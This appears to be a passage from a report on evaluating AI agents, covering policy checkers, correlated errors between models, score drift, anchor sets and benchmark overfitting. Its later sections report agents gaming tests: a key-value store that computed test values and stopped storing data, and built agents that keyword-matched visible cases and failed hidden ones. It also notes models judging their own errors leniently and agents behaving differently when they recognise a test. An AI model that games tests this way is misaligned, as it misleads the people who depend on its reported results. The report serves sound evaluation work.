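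The telecom gains also depend on which model simulates the customer. When gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4.1 in that role, the gain disappeared, with pass^3 changing by −1.8 points (95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4). Another difference in telecom is also unexplained. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97.4% with a smaller version of Kev, instead of 80.7%, yet the two versions made the same decision in 97% of 609 replayed cases. Something other than the quality of the checker's decisions apparently changed these scores by many points.

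### Choosing a threshold

A checker that gives a probability needs a cutoff for blocking. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, describe a method for choosing it. Their system runs office tasks on a computer from stored programs. Before each step that changes something, a model looks at the screen and answers whether the step should run now. The software takes the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" and computes

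p_no = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

It blocks the step if p_no is at least a threshold θ.

To set θ, the team runs the checker in shadow mode, where the checker records p_no for every step but blocks nothing. The team then labels each run as a success or a failure. Any block the checker would have made in a successful run counts as a wrong block. The team decides what share of successful runs it is willing to interrupt and picks the lowest θ that stays within that limit, because a lower θ catches more failures.

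Suppose an airline collects 200 successful runs and 50 failed ones:

| Threshold | Successful runs interrupted | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 (15%) | 35 |
| 0.7 | 16 (8%) | 27 |
| 0.9 | 6 (3%) | 14 |

If it accepts interruptions in 10% of successful runs, it should choose 0.7. This works even if the probabilities aren't well calibrated, as long as bad steps tend to get a higher p_no than good ones. The labels are crude, though, because a block in a failed run counts as a catch even if that step was fine, and a block in a successful run counts as wrong even if the step was a mistake that the program later repaired.

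A threshold set for one model can be wrong for another. Suh and colleagues ran the checker with two models at a threshold of 0.78 and started some programs from unexpected screens, which produced 24 steps that the checker should have blocked. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B missed 17 and interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs in any setting. Qwen3.8-27B missed six but interrupted between 9.4% and 25.0% of correct runs. A team that replaces its checker's model therefore needs to repeat the shadow run.

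JevAct's 5% cutoff causes few false blocks but misses most incorrect calls. On 260 labelled airline calls, Kev flagged two of the 159 correct ones and 32 of the 101 incorrect ones. A smaller version caught 10 of the incorrect ones. On the shorter inputs, raising the smaller model's cutoff to 10% increased the number of incorrect calls it caught from 8 to 16 without adding a false block. The researchers chose the 10% cutoff using the same labels, so it might do worse on new calls.

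No threshold could catch all 101 incorrect calls. In 42 of them, the agent broke none of the conditions in the questions, because the questions cover the airline's policy but not what each customer wanted.

### Guiding the whole workflow

PolicyGuard runs only when the agent tries to change a record, which is often too late in telecom. The agent can break the required order of steps without calling any tool, for example by telling a customer to reset her phone before finding out what is wrong. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), a later system, uses a model to turn the policy into a graph of steps and branches. Before the agent answers each customer message, a checker finds the first step that is still undone and tells the agent to do it. Code stores the position in the graph, so the checker doesn't have to work it out again each time.

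With GPT-5.4 as both agent and checker, PolicyGuide raised average pass^4 across airline, retail and telecom from 42% to 62%. Most of the gain came from telecom, where pass^4 rose from 19% to 61%, while PolicyGuard reached only 20%. On the airline tasks, PolicyGuide beat PolicyGuard by only two tasks. It completed four more of the tasks that required a change but failed two more of those that required a refusal.

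On a 40-task telecom subset, giving the agent the graph without the external checker raised pass^4 from 25% to only 32.5%, compared to 67.5% with the checker. On a similar retail subset, the graph alone lowered pass^4 from 57.5% to 35%.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out that a workflow can pass every individual check and still break the policy as a whole. For example, if staff must approve refunds above $500, an agent could issue four $150 refunds to the same customer, and a rule that checks each refund separately would allow them all. The check needs to include the customer's earlier refunds, which code can add up from the airline's records.

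### Is a second model an independent check?

PolicyGuard's checker was separate from the agent but used the same model. To test whether the separation mattered, Kang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review its own proposed changes with the same policy and checklist. This self-check raised pass^4 from 46% to 50%, while the separate checker raised it to 58%. The difference is four tasks on one model, so it is only modest evidence that separation helps. The comparison did not test a checker that used a different model from the agent.

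Self-checking has value. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands. The agents tried to verify their work in 99.5% of cases, and their accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the first complete solution and the final one. But they missed many errors and repaired only about half of those they found.

There is also evidence that models are lenient towards their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each answer. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the researchers allowed for some models being more lenient in general. This is a reason to use a checker from another model family, although that checker may still make many of the same mistakes.

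Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often that happens. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the agent approves 10% of the refund requests it should deny, and the checker would approve 5% of the same requests. If their errors are independent, both approve 0.5% of these requests, so the checker catches 95% of the agent's mistakes. If the checker errs only where the agent does, both approve 5%, so the checker catches only half of the agent's mistakes, even though its own error rate hasn't changed.

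Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true-or-false claims, partly by reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one way of reading it, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. In the refund example, that difference would lower the rate of shared mistakes from 2.9% to 2.2%. Halving the checker's error rate instead would lower it to 1.9%. In the tests themselves, mixing families lowered shared errors only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the judgments, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors.

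*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found more encouraging results when it compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 as graders. Their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Errors with this little overlap can still be correlated. If overlap means the number of errors both models made divided by the number at least one made, two independent graders that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%.

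Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models.

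A second model is therefore a partly independent check. An airline can measure how independent it is by giving it a sample of wrong actions from the airline's own agent and counting how many it blocks. The sample needs to come from that agent because the checker could block a much larger share of another agent's mistakes. Code that reads the database is less likely to repeat the agent's misreading of a conversation, but if a model wrote the code and misunderstood the policy, the code may contain the same error the agent makes.

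Checkers are usually cheap enough to use. PolicyGuard added 0.7 to 1.6 cents to the cost of each airline conversation, and Kev's judgments in JevAct cost less than 0.2 cents per task. PolicyGuide costs about 40 cents per conversation, far less than the $10 assumed earlier for asking a staff member. Delay may matter more to customers. PolicyGuard added 13 seconds to the average task with GPT-5.4 and 45 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as the checker removed nearly all the delay for GPT-5.4 but halved the gain in pass^4, from 12 points to 6.

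## How scores drift when the agent, the tasks or the grader change

Drift is any change over time in the agent, its surroundings, the tasks or the grader that makes old and new scores incomparable. If an airline's agent passes 78% of its tests in May and 69% in June, the agent may have become worse. The score may also have dropped because a website that the tests rely on closed, the airline rewrote its refund policy, or the grading model's provider updated it.

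A test suite that nobody edits reacts differently to each source of drift:

| What changes | What a fixed suite shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model or settings | A different score, if the tests cover the affected cases | Faults limited to long sessions, rare requests or certain servers |
| Tools and websites | Failures if it uses live tools, nothing if it uses frozen copies | With live tools, whether the agent is at fault; with copies, the whole change |
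| The policy | Failures when the agent correctly follows the new policy | Everything, if the agent also still follows the old policy |
| The requests that arrive | Nothing | How the agent handles the new mix |
| The grader | A different score for the same work | Whether the agent or the grader changed |
| The computing set-up | A different score for the same agent | Whether the agent decides worse or only ran out of time or memory |

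### An agent that got worse while its tests passed

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results. It reversed the change on April 7.
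- On March 26, it released an update that was supposed to delete old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it told the agent to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final response. This made the agent's code worse, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

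The session bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's staff, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle. The word limits passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found their effect only when it ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One of these tests showed a 3% drop.

Users noticed the change before it showed up in tests. Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic says it could not easily distinguish such complaints from the usual variation in feedback at first.

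A 3% drop is also easy to miss in a single run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points, even at temperature zero. Two runs of an unchanged agent can therefore differ by four points.

The previous summer, Anthropic had a similar problem with the servers that run its models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a fault that began on August 5, 2025 sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. After a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour of August 31. In a suite of 500 single-request tasks, the original fault would have affected about four tasks, lowering the score by at most 0.8 points. A suite that ran on separate test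 servers would not have detected it. Anthropic said it would run tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

### Tools, policies and customers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked publicly hosted MCP servers every week and found that the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Between the first and latest versions of 515 servers, developers modified or withdrew 54.6% of the original tools.

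To measure the effect on agents, they had a model rewrite the tools of 123 servers, imitating the kinds of change found in real updates. GPT-5.4's performance on the tasks fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Adding or altering tools caused most of the decline, while removing redundant ones made little difference. Scores on a suite like τ-bench, which comes with its own tools, would not reflect such changes. Testers can create later versions of the tools themselves, as *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does for an airline-booking environment.

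Some tool changes cause silent failures. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes an agent that asks a catalogue how many samples meet two conditions. The documentation slightly misnames one filter, so the catalogue ignores that filter and returns a count for the other condition alone. When the researchers planted this error in the documentation of nine real services, 89.8% of the answers were wrong. Checking each request against the service's published list of parameters reduced the error rate to 21.0%.

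A policy change can make an agent's score too low or too high. Suppose the airline extends its 24-hour cancellation period to 48 hours. If it updates the agent's instructions but not the tests, the agent will fail a test for correctly refunding a 30-hour-old booking. If it updates neither, the agent will keep its high score while wrongly refusing refunds to real customers. Recording which policy clause each test depends on makes it easy to find the tests that need a new answer.

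The score on a fixed suite also doesn't reflect changes in what customers request. Suppose the agent succeeds with 90% of ordinary requests and 60% of requests about storm cancellations. If a tenth of the tests are about storm cancellations, the agent scores 87%. In a week when half the real requests are about them, its success rate is 75%. The airline can correct for this by weighting the test results to match the current mix of requests, but only for kinds of request that the suite contains.

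New kinds of request can also make a grader less accurate, even if its model and instructions stay the same. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) studied this in *PromptOps* with a grader for online shopping conversations. After they changed the distribution of human scores in the stream of conversations, repeatedly revising the grader's instructions could restore its agreement with people, but no method or schedule worked best in every setting. The experiments used existing human ratings as feedback, whereas an airline would have to collect its own.

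### The same agent on different machines

An agent's score can change even if the agent, tasks and grader stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of 89 command-line tasks, under six settings for computing resources. The strictest setting shut down a task's environment as soon as it exceeded the recommended allowance, and the most generous had no limit. The agent scored six points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

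Only part of the gain came from avoiding crashes. Raising the limit to three times the recommended level cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the change in score was within the range expected by chance. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the agent could use methods that needed more memory. On SWE-bench, providing five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about score differences of less than three points between agents unless their set-ups match.

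Time limits can affect scores even more. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, ran GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The model scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex than with a harness called Terminus-2. Most of the gap disappeared when they extended the time limits up to 32-fold, so Terminus-2 scored lower mainly because it was slower. Slow responses from a model provider's busy servers could therefore lower a score even if the agent's decisions stayed the same.

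### One grader, two opposite results

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports an experiment that gave opposite results a month apart. An agent chose among eleven ways of answering, GPT-4o judged its answers, and the agent then favoured the ways that won. Liu measured how far preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another, with 0 meaning not at all and anything above 0.5 counting as strong.

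In May 2026, eight runs averaged 1.176. In June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same procedure and the same dated version of GPT-4o, and all eight runs gave exactly 0.

The evidence doesn't establish Liu's conclusion that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. Liu accessed GPT-4o through a third-party service for both batches. When Liu used a different service on June 27, the strong effect returned, with an average of 0.986. The first service may have changed something, or the June runs may have had a technical fault. This is a single case, but it shows that an unchanged model name doesn't guarantee an unchanged grader. A researcher who had run only one batch would have had no reason to doubt the result.

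### Anchor sets

A reported pass rate depends on both the agent's success rate and the grader's errors, so a falling score could come from either. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates them with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with human labels that never change. For an airline, the items would be stored trajectories. The method has four steps:

1. Before monitoring starts, people label the anchors and the grader scores them. The average difference between the two is the baseline.
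2. While the grader scores new work, it also rescores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, such as after every five new items.
3. One alarm watches the scores for new work, and another watches whether the grader's scores on the anchors have moved away from the baseline.
4. If the anchor alarm goes off, the grader has changed. If only the other alarm goes off, the cause is the agent or the requests it receives.

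Rescoring anchors can reveal grader drift because each anchor is a stored trajectory with a fixed label. Later changes to the agent, its tools or its customers can't alter the trajectory or the label, so only a change in the grader can systematically shift an anchor's score.

For example, suppose the airline's agent succeeds 80% of the time, and its grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. The anchor set has 100 trajectories that people passed and 100 that they failed. Then the agent may worsen to 70%, and an update may make the grader stricter, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%:

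| Agent | Grader | Pass rate on new work | Anchors passed (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 78% | 105 |
| Worse | Unchanged | 69.5% | 105 |
| Unchanged | Stricter | 69% | 90 |
| Worse | Stricter | 61% | 90 |

The pass rate on new work is almost the same in the second and third rows, but the anchors distinguish them.

In the last row, the anchors show that the grader changed but not that the agent did. Under Li's rule, the airline would report only a grader change in such cases. It can also estimate the agent's actual score by measuring the new grader's sensitivity and specificity on the anchors and applying the Rogan–Gladen correction, which gives (0.61 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1), or 70%. With 100 anchors of each kind, the 95% confidence interval is about six points either side, just narrow enough to show that the agent has worsened.

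Anchors can also reveal a change in the grader when the score hasn't moved. If the update had instead made the grader more lenient, with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 70%, the worse agent would still have scored 78%, but the grader would have passed 129 anchors instead of 105. Testers should also count the good and bad anchors separately, because a grader that wrongly fails five more good trajectories and wrongly passes five more bad ones still passes 105 in total.

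### An alarm that can run all the time

The airline will want to check for drift continuously, but ordinary significance tests aren't valid when used this way. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run, so the chance of at least one grows with every repetition. When Li repeated such a test after each new anchor score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

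Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the grader has changed. Let y be the grader's score for an anchor and h the human label, both between 0 and 1, and let

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

so that g is 0.5 when they agree. If q is the average of g at the start, the test begins with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each rescoring by

1 + λ(q − g)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which may depend on past results but not on the next one. The stake tends to grow if the grader has become stricter. A second bet with the opposite sign covers the case where it has become more lenient.

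If the grader hasn't changed, q − g averages zero and the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, a stake that starts at 1 and can't fall below zero then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often anyone checks it. For a grader that scores five criteria, Li runs ten bets, one in each direction for each criterion. Raising an alarm when any bet reaches 100 therefore keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 10% or less.

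Suppose q is 0.5 and the new grader scores every anchor 0.2 lower than before. Then g is 0.4, and with λ = 1 each rescoring multiplies the stake by 1.1. The stake passes 100 after 49 rescorings. If the grader rescores one anchor for every five new items, that takes 245 new items. Real scores vary, so reaching 100 would usually take longer.

Li tested the method on chatbot answers and summaries, not on agents' trajectories. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. With 200 anchors, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries. With 50 anchors and a quarter as many rescorings, it detected the switch in only four of 60 streams of each type.

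Too few anchors can also lead the airline to blame its agent for a change in the grader. A stricter grader lowers the scores of new work too, so the alarm for new work may go off before the one for the anchors. Li's method therefore waits for a set number of further items before attributing the drop to the agent. In a test on chatbot answers with an artificially stricter grader, the method used a 50-item wait and wrongly attributed the drop to the agent in 48 of 60 streams with the smaller anchor set, but in none with the larger one. A longer wait reduces such mistakes but delays the response when the agent has become worse.

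The human labels can also become outdated. If the airline extends its cancellation period, a grader that correctly applies the new policy will disagree with anchors labelled under the old one. People then have to relabel the affected anchors and set a new baseline.

### Replacing the grader

An airline that knowingly switches to a newer grader might hope to convert its old scores with a formula. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this idea in a study of 14,882 grader calls. Their main experiment had the old and new versions of three open models score the same proposals for machine-learning research:

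| Update | Effect on scores | Rank agreement | Change in the top 30% | Due to the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change on average | 0.51 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | 0.18 | 59% | 14 points |

Rank agreement is 1 if two versions put the proposals in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The last column leaves out the changes that occur when the same version scores everything twice. Random variation accounts for most of the turnover with Qwen and Mistral but very little with Gemma.

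A formula turns each old score into one new score, so it can't restore an order that has changed. Suppose the old grader gave trajectory A 6 points and trajectory B 7, and the new grader gives A 7 and B 6. A formula that keeps higher scores higher still puts B first. One that swaps 6 and 7 fixes this pair but reverses every other pair with those scores, including pairs that both graders rank the same way. For Qwen and Gemma, the best straight-line formula explained less than 8% of the variation in how much individual proposals' scores changed, although a formula could correct most of Qwen's average shift.

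The new Mistral model had a different problem. It wrote specific comments about each proposal but gave almost every proposal the same score, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed this.

Zhang and Yang propose testing a new grader with about 200 calls on anchors that include known good and flawed items. Testers then ask three questions in order:

1. Can the grader still tell good work from bad? If more than half of its scores are identical, or if good and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations, don't use it.
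2. Has the order changed? If the two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself on a second pass, rescore the old work with the new grader or keep the old grader.
3. Has only the general level moved? If more than 10% of the anchors end up on the other side of the pass mark, recalibrate by fitting a formula to the anchors.

The order of the questions is sensible, but the thresholds are conventions that Zhang and Yang chose after seeing much of their data. On the full set of proposals, rankings changed by more than random variation in all three updates. Applied strictly, the rule therefore requires rescoring even for the Qwen update, which Zhang and Yang describe as mainly a change in the level of scores.

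Recalibration can also leave many errors. Under the rule, a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 called for recalibration. The two versions put 33% of proposals on different sides of the pass mark, and the formula reduced this only to 19%. An airline that has kept its old trajectories should usually rescore them.

### Counting changed decisions

When the airline updates its agent, it can also compare the two versions case by case. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple statistic for this, the share of requests on which the versions decide differently:

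D = Pr[old decision ≠ new decision]

A decision here is a type of outcome, such as answering, declining, passing the request to staff or carrying out an action. Suppose the airline runs both versions of the agent on 200 refund requests and their decisions differ on 18, so D, the share of requests with different decisions, is 9%. If the new version corrects ten old mistakes and makes eight new ones, the success rate rises by only one point. The agent would seem almost unchanged from that score alone, but comparing the decisions shows which 18 requests someone should read.

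Abbas and colleagues point out that D doesn't show whether a change is an improvement. It also misses changes within a type of outcome. If both versions approve a refund but the new one pays the wrong amount, the decision counts as unchanged. Testers estimate D on a fixed set of requests, so it doesn't measure changes on requests outside that set.

Random variation can also make an agent's decisions differ between runs. An agent that makes the right one of two possible decisions 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, will disagree with itself on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of repeated requests. The airline should therefore first run the old version twice on the same requests. If its decisions differ on 8% of them, a D of 9% is little evidence that the update changed anything.

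### Freeze the suite or refresh it?

A suite that never changes becomes outdated, but changing it means new scores are no longer directly comparable with old ones. People and AI models reviewed the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 before its release, and its creators also tested for ways to cheat. Buchanan and colleagues still found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks. In 12 of those tasks, the cause was an outside change after release, such as a new version of a software package.

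The repairs changed individual agents' scores by up to 12 points. The ranking of 19 agents stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.958, although some agents moved by up to three places. A published ranking may therefore stay roughly right for longer than its scores.

Rerunning each task's reference solution at regular intervals takes little effort and can reveal tasks that have broken. This check would have caught every case of outside change that Buchanan and colleagues found. It would not catch a change in the airline's policy, because the old solution would still produce the old expected database.

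If users repair their own copies of a benchmark, scores reported under the same name can come from different tests. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, reports that a model's developers updated the software versions in many Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks before running them.

Keeping some tasks in both the old and new suites lets evaluators compare agents on the same tasks even after the suite changes. Suppose an airline's old suite had 100 tasks, and the new one keeps 40 of them and adds 60. Last year's agent scored 70% on the old suite, and this year's scores 66% on the new one. But on the 40 shared tasks, last year's agent passed 28 and this year's passes 32. The lower overall score therefore probably reflects harder new tasks rather than a worse agent.

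The shared tasks can also put both suites on one scale. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses the Rasch model, which assumes that the chance of passing depends only on the difference between an agent's ability θ and a task's difficulty β:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

If the shared tasks are treated as equally difficult, this year's agent is 0.54 units more able than last year's. This year's agent passed 34 of the 60 new tasks. If these are also equally difficult, the model predicts that last year's agent would pass about 26 of them. Together with its passes on the shared tasks, that gives it about 54% on the new suite. But with only 40 shared tasks, the agents' difference of four passes could easily be due to chance.

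If the airline can still run last year's agent, it should test it on the new suite directly. Running the same models on different sets of tasks is also how *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) puts the tasks on one scale of difficulty. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions of Terminal-Bench and found that, on average,

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

An agent that scored 60% on the old version would be expected to score 64.5% on the new one. But Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored more than seven points above what would be expected from its old score, so converting old scores is much less accurate than running the agent again.

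Version numbers can show how much rework a benchmark update requires. The Terminal-Bench team adopted such a system with version 4.0, which removed eight tasks and fixed 19. If the first number changes, users have to rerun their agents because the tasks or resources have changed. If the second changes, only the grading has changed, so users can regrade stored trials. If the third changes, old results remain valid.

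Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a permanent set of cases and a fresh one. The permanent set needs to be fairly large, however. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) took random subsets of a suite of about 520 tests and measured how closely they tracked an evolving agent's pass rate on the full suite. With 50 tests, the estimate was off by 4.6 points on average, and with 200 it was off by 1.8. An airline that relied on 50 permanent tests could easily miss a decline of three points.

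## Good scores that do not carry over to real work

A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, recounts an example from Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, in which a coding agent made a key-value store about six times faster. The new version passed every test, but it had stopped storing data. The values in the tests followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated them instead of looking them up.

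*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which Stoica co-wrote, uses this case to illustrate two gaps. The requirement gap covers whatever people need from a program but leave out of its written requirements. Nobody had written that the database must keep the values its users supply, because it seemed too obvious. The model gap is the difference between the operating conditions testers assume (their "model", not an AI model) and those in real use. The tests used predictable values, but real users save values that no program could calculate.

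Narrowing one gap can leave the other open. Tests with random values would have forced the program to keep the data somewhere, but it could still have lost everything in a power cut if nobody had required the data to survive one. A formal proof closes neither gap, because it shows only that the program meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in a changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. One reason is that people often discover what they want only when they see something they don't want. For example, a company may not realise that large refunds need human approval until its agent has paid out a four-figure sum. The gaps are smaller for some work, though. An airline can write down its cancellation rule much more completely than a traveller can describe a good holiday.

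A correct and recent score can fail to carry over to real work for four reasons:

- The agent knew the answers in advance.
- The agent, or the people developing it, fitted the solution to the visible tests, as with the key-value store.
- The tasks were unlike real work.
- The agent recognised the test and behaved differently because of it.

### Answers known in advance

Contamination means that a model's training data included test material, so the model may recall an answer it couldn't have worked out. OpenAI found this with SWE-bench Verified. An agent can also look up an answer during the trial, as the Princeton team found with GAIA.

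Suppose an agent knows the answers to a share k of the tasks and can solve a share p of the rest. Then

score = k + (1 − k)p

An agent that has memorized the answers to 30% of a test's tasks and can solve 60% of the rest will score 72%. It will rank above an agent that can solve 70% of the tasks and has memorized none of the answers. Testers can't work out an agent's true ability from its score without knowing what share of the answers it has memorized, which is hard to measure because developers rarely publish their training data.

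Looking up answers during a test is easier to prevent. *WildClawBench*, a suite of 60 tasks for the open-source assistant OpenClaw, adds the answers and grading scripts only after the agent has finished. If an airline writes tests about its own policy and keeps them private, contamination is unlikely. The airline is more likely to fit its agent to the tests by accident.

### Solutions fitted to the visible tests

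Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of fitting in *AgentSWE* by asking coding agents to build or improve other agents. In ten of the 25 tasks, the coding agent starts with an empty folder and a written requirement, such as a request for an agent that translates scientific PDFs. In another ten, it has to add features to an existing agent, and in the other five it tries to raise a working agent's score on a benchmark.

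In the first 20 tasks, the coding agent sees two example cases and gets feedback on them. The researchers then freeze the agent it has built and run that agent on six hidden cases.

Five models each attempted the ten build-from-scratch tasks once, for a total of 50 attempts. In 11 of these, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, compared with 11.2 across all 50 attempts.

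The clearest example is a database-analysis agent built by Qwen3.6. The agent searched each request for phrases from the two examples, such as "recognized net sales", and ran queries written for those examples. It scored 96 on them. On five of the six hidden cases, it stopped after a hundredth of a second because it didn't recognise the type of request. On the sixth, it looked for a table that didn't exist.

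Many of the other failures were simply programs that stopped with an error or ran out of time. Of the 270 runs on hidden cases that Wang and colleagues recorded, 157 (58.1%) produced no valid result, nearly always for one of these reasons. The remaining 113 runs averaged about 27 points, based on the published scores. If every run had scored like these, the average would still have been far below 90.

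Wang and colleagues don't separate the points lost to overfitting on these tasks from those lost to execution failure. The two overlap, since Qwen3.6's six failures count as execution failures even though overfitting caused them. The hidden cases also covered parts of the written requirement that the examples left out, so an agent that had simply not finished the work would do badly on them too.

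The five tasks that ask for a higher benchmark score are better evidence of overfitting, because their visible and hidden cases come from the same pool:

| | Visible cases | Hidden cases |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven agents built from scratch that scored 90 or more | at least 90 | 9.9 |
| Ten agents built from scratch with a longer time limit | 70.3 | 31.5 |
| Average gain from improving a working agent | 13.1 points | 1.8 points |

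The researchers found that the coding agent had tailored its changes to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 attempts to improve an agent. In one attempt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote instructions for each visible type of task and used keywords to choose between them. The improved agent's score rose by 59.4 points on the visible cases but fell by 15.1 on the hidden ones.

Some of the 13.1 points were luck, because the researchers kept whichever of up to five versions did best on the visible cases. Luck can also inflate the scores at an airline whose developers never look for shortcuts. Suppose they try 20 versions of the agent's instructions on 50 tests, and every version has a true success rate of 80%. If the results are independent, the best version will score about 90% on average on those tests, but about 80% on new ones.

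The models in the main comparison, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were not the strongest available in late 2026. Newer models may do better, but they would not remove the luck that comes from choosing the best of many versions.

### Tests that are tidier than the work

Many office tasks are messier than the incomplete and confusing requests that customers send airlines. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) combined 12 models with five harnesses and ran 53,100 trials on 100 everyday tasks based on more than 10 million user requests. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) reports that a typical request is only 43 words long and comes with 188 files, which may include outdated records, similar-looking accounts and malicious instructions.

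Agents running on the leading models did not complete nearly four in ten of their attempts. GPT-6 Astra completed 62.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%.

Ninety of the tasks have about eight criteria each, and an agent fails a task if it misses any required criterion. An agent that met each of eight criteria 94% of the time, independently, would complete only 61% of such tasks.

One task asked for a restaurant for a group dinner. Agents chose the right one in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only because the answer didn't name the files that supported the choice. Without that criterion, the pass rate would have been 91% instead of 29%. An accountant reconciling payments would care about the files, but someone planning a dinner might not. Since 77 of the 100 tasks check whether the answer names its sources, how well the overall score reflects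 an agent's usefulness could depend heavily on how much the user cares about sources.

Agents also left out information that users would miss more. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of failures involved omitted information, and that the agent had already found it in 87% of those cases.

GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times, so its results were inconsistent on about a quarter of the tasks. Koc notes that some of this inconsistency may come from the grader, which judged each run only once.

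Koc works for the foundation behind OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses and the one with the highest average score. But the harnesses' averages ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%, so this affiliation hardly affects the main result.

Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Human graders gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

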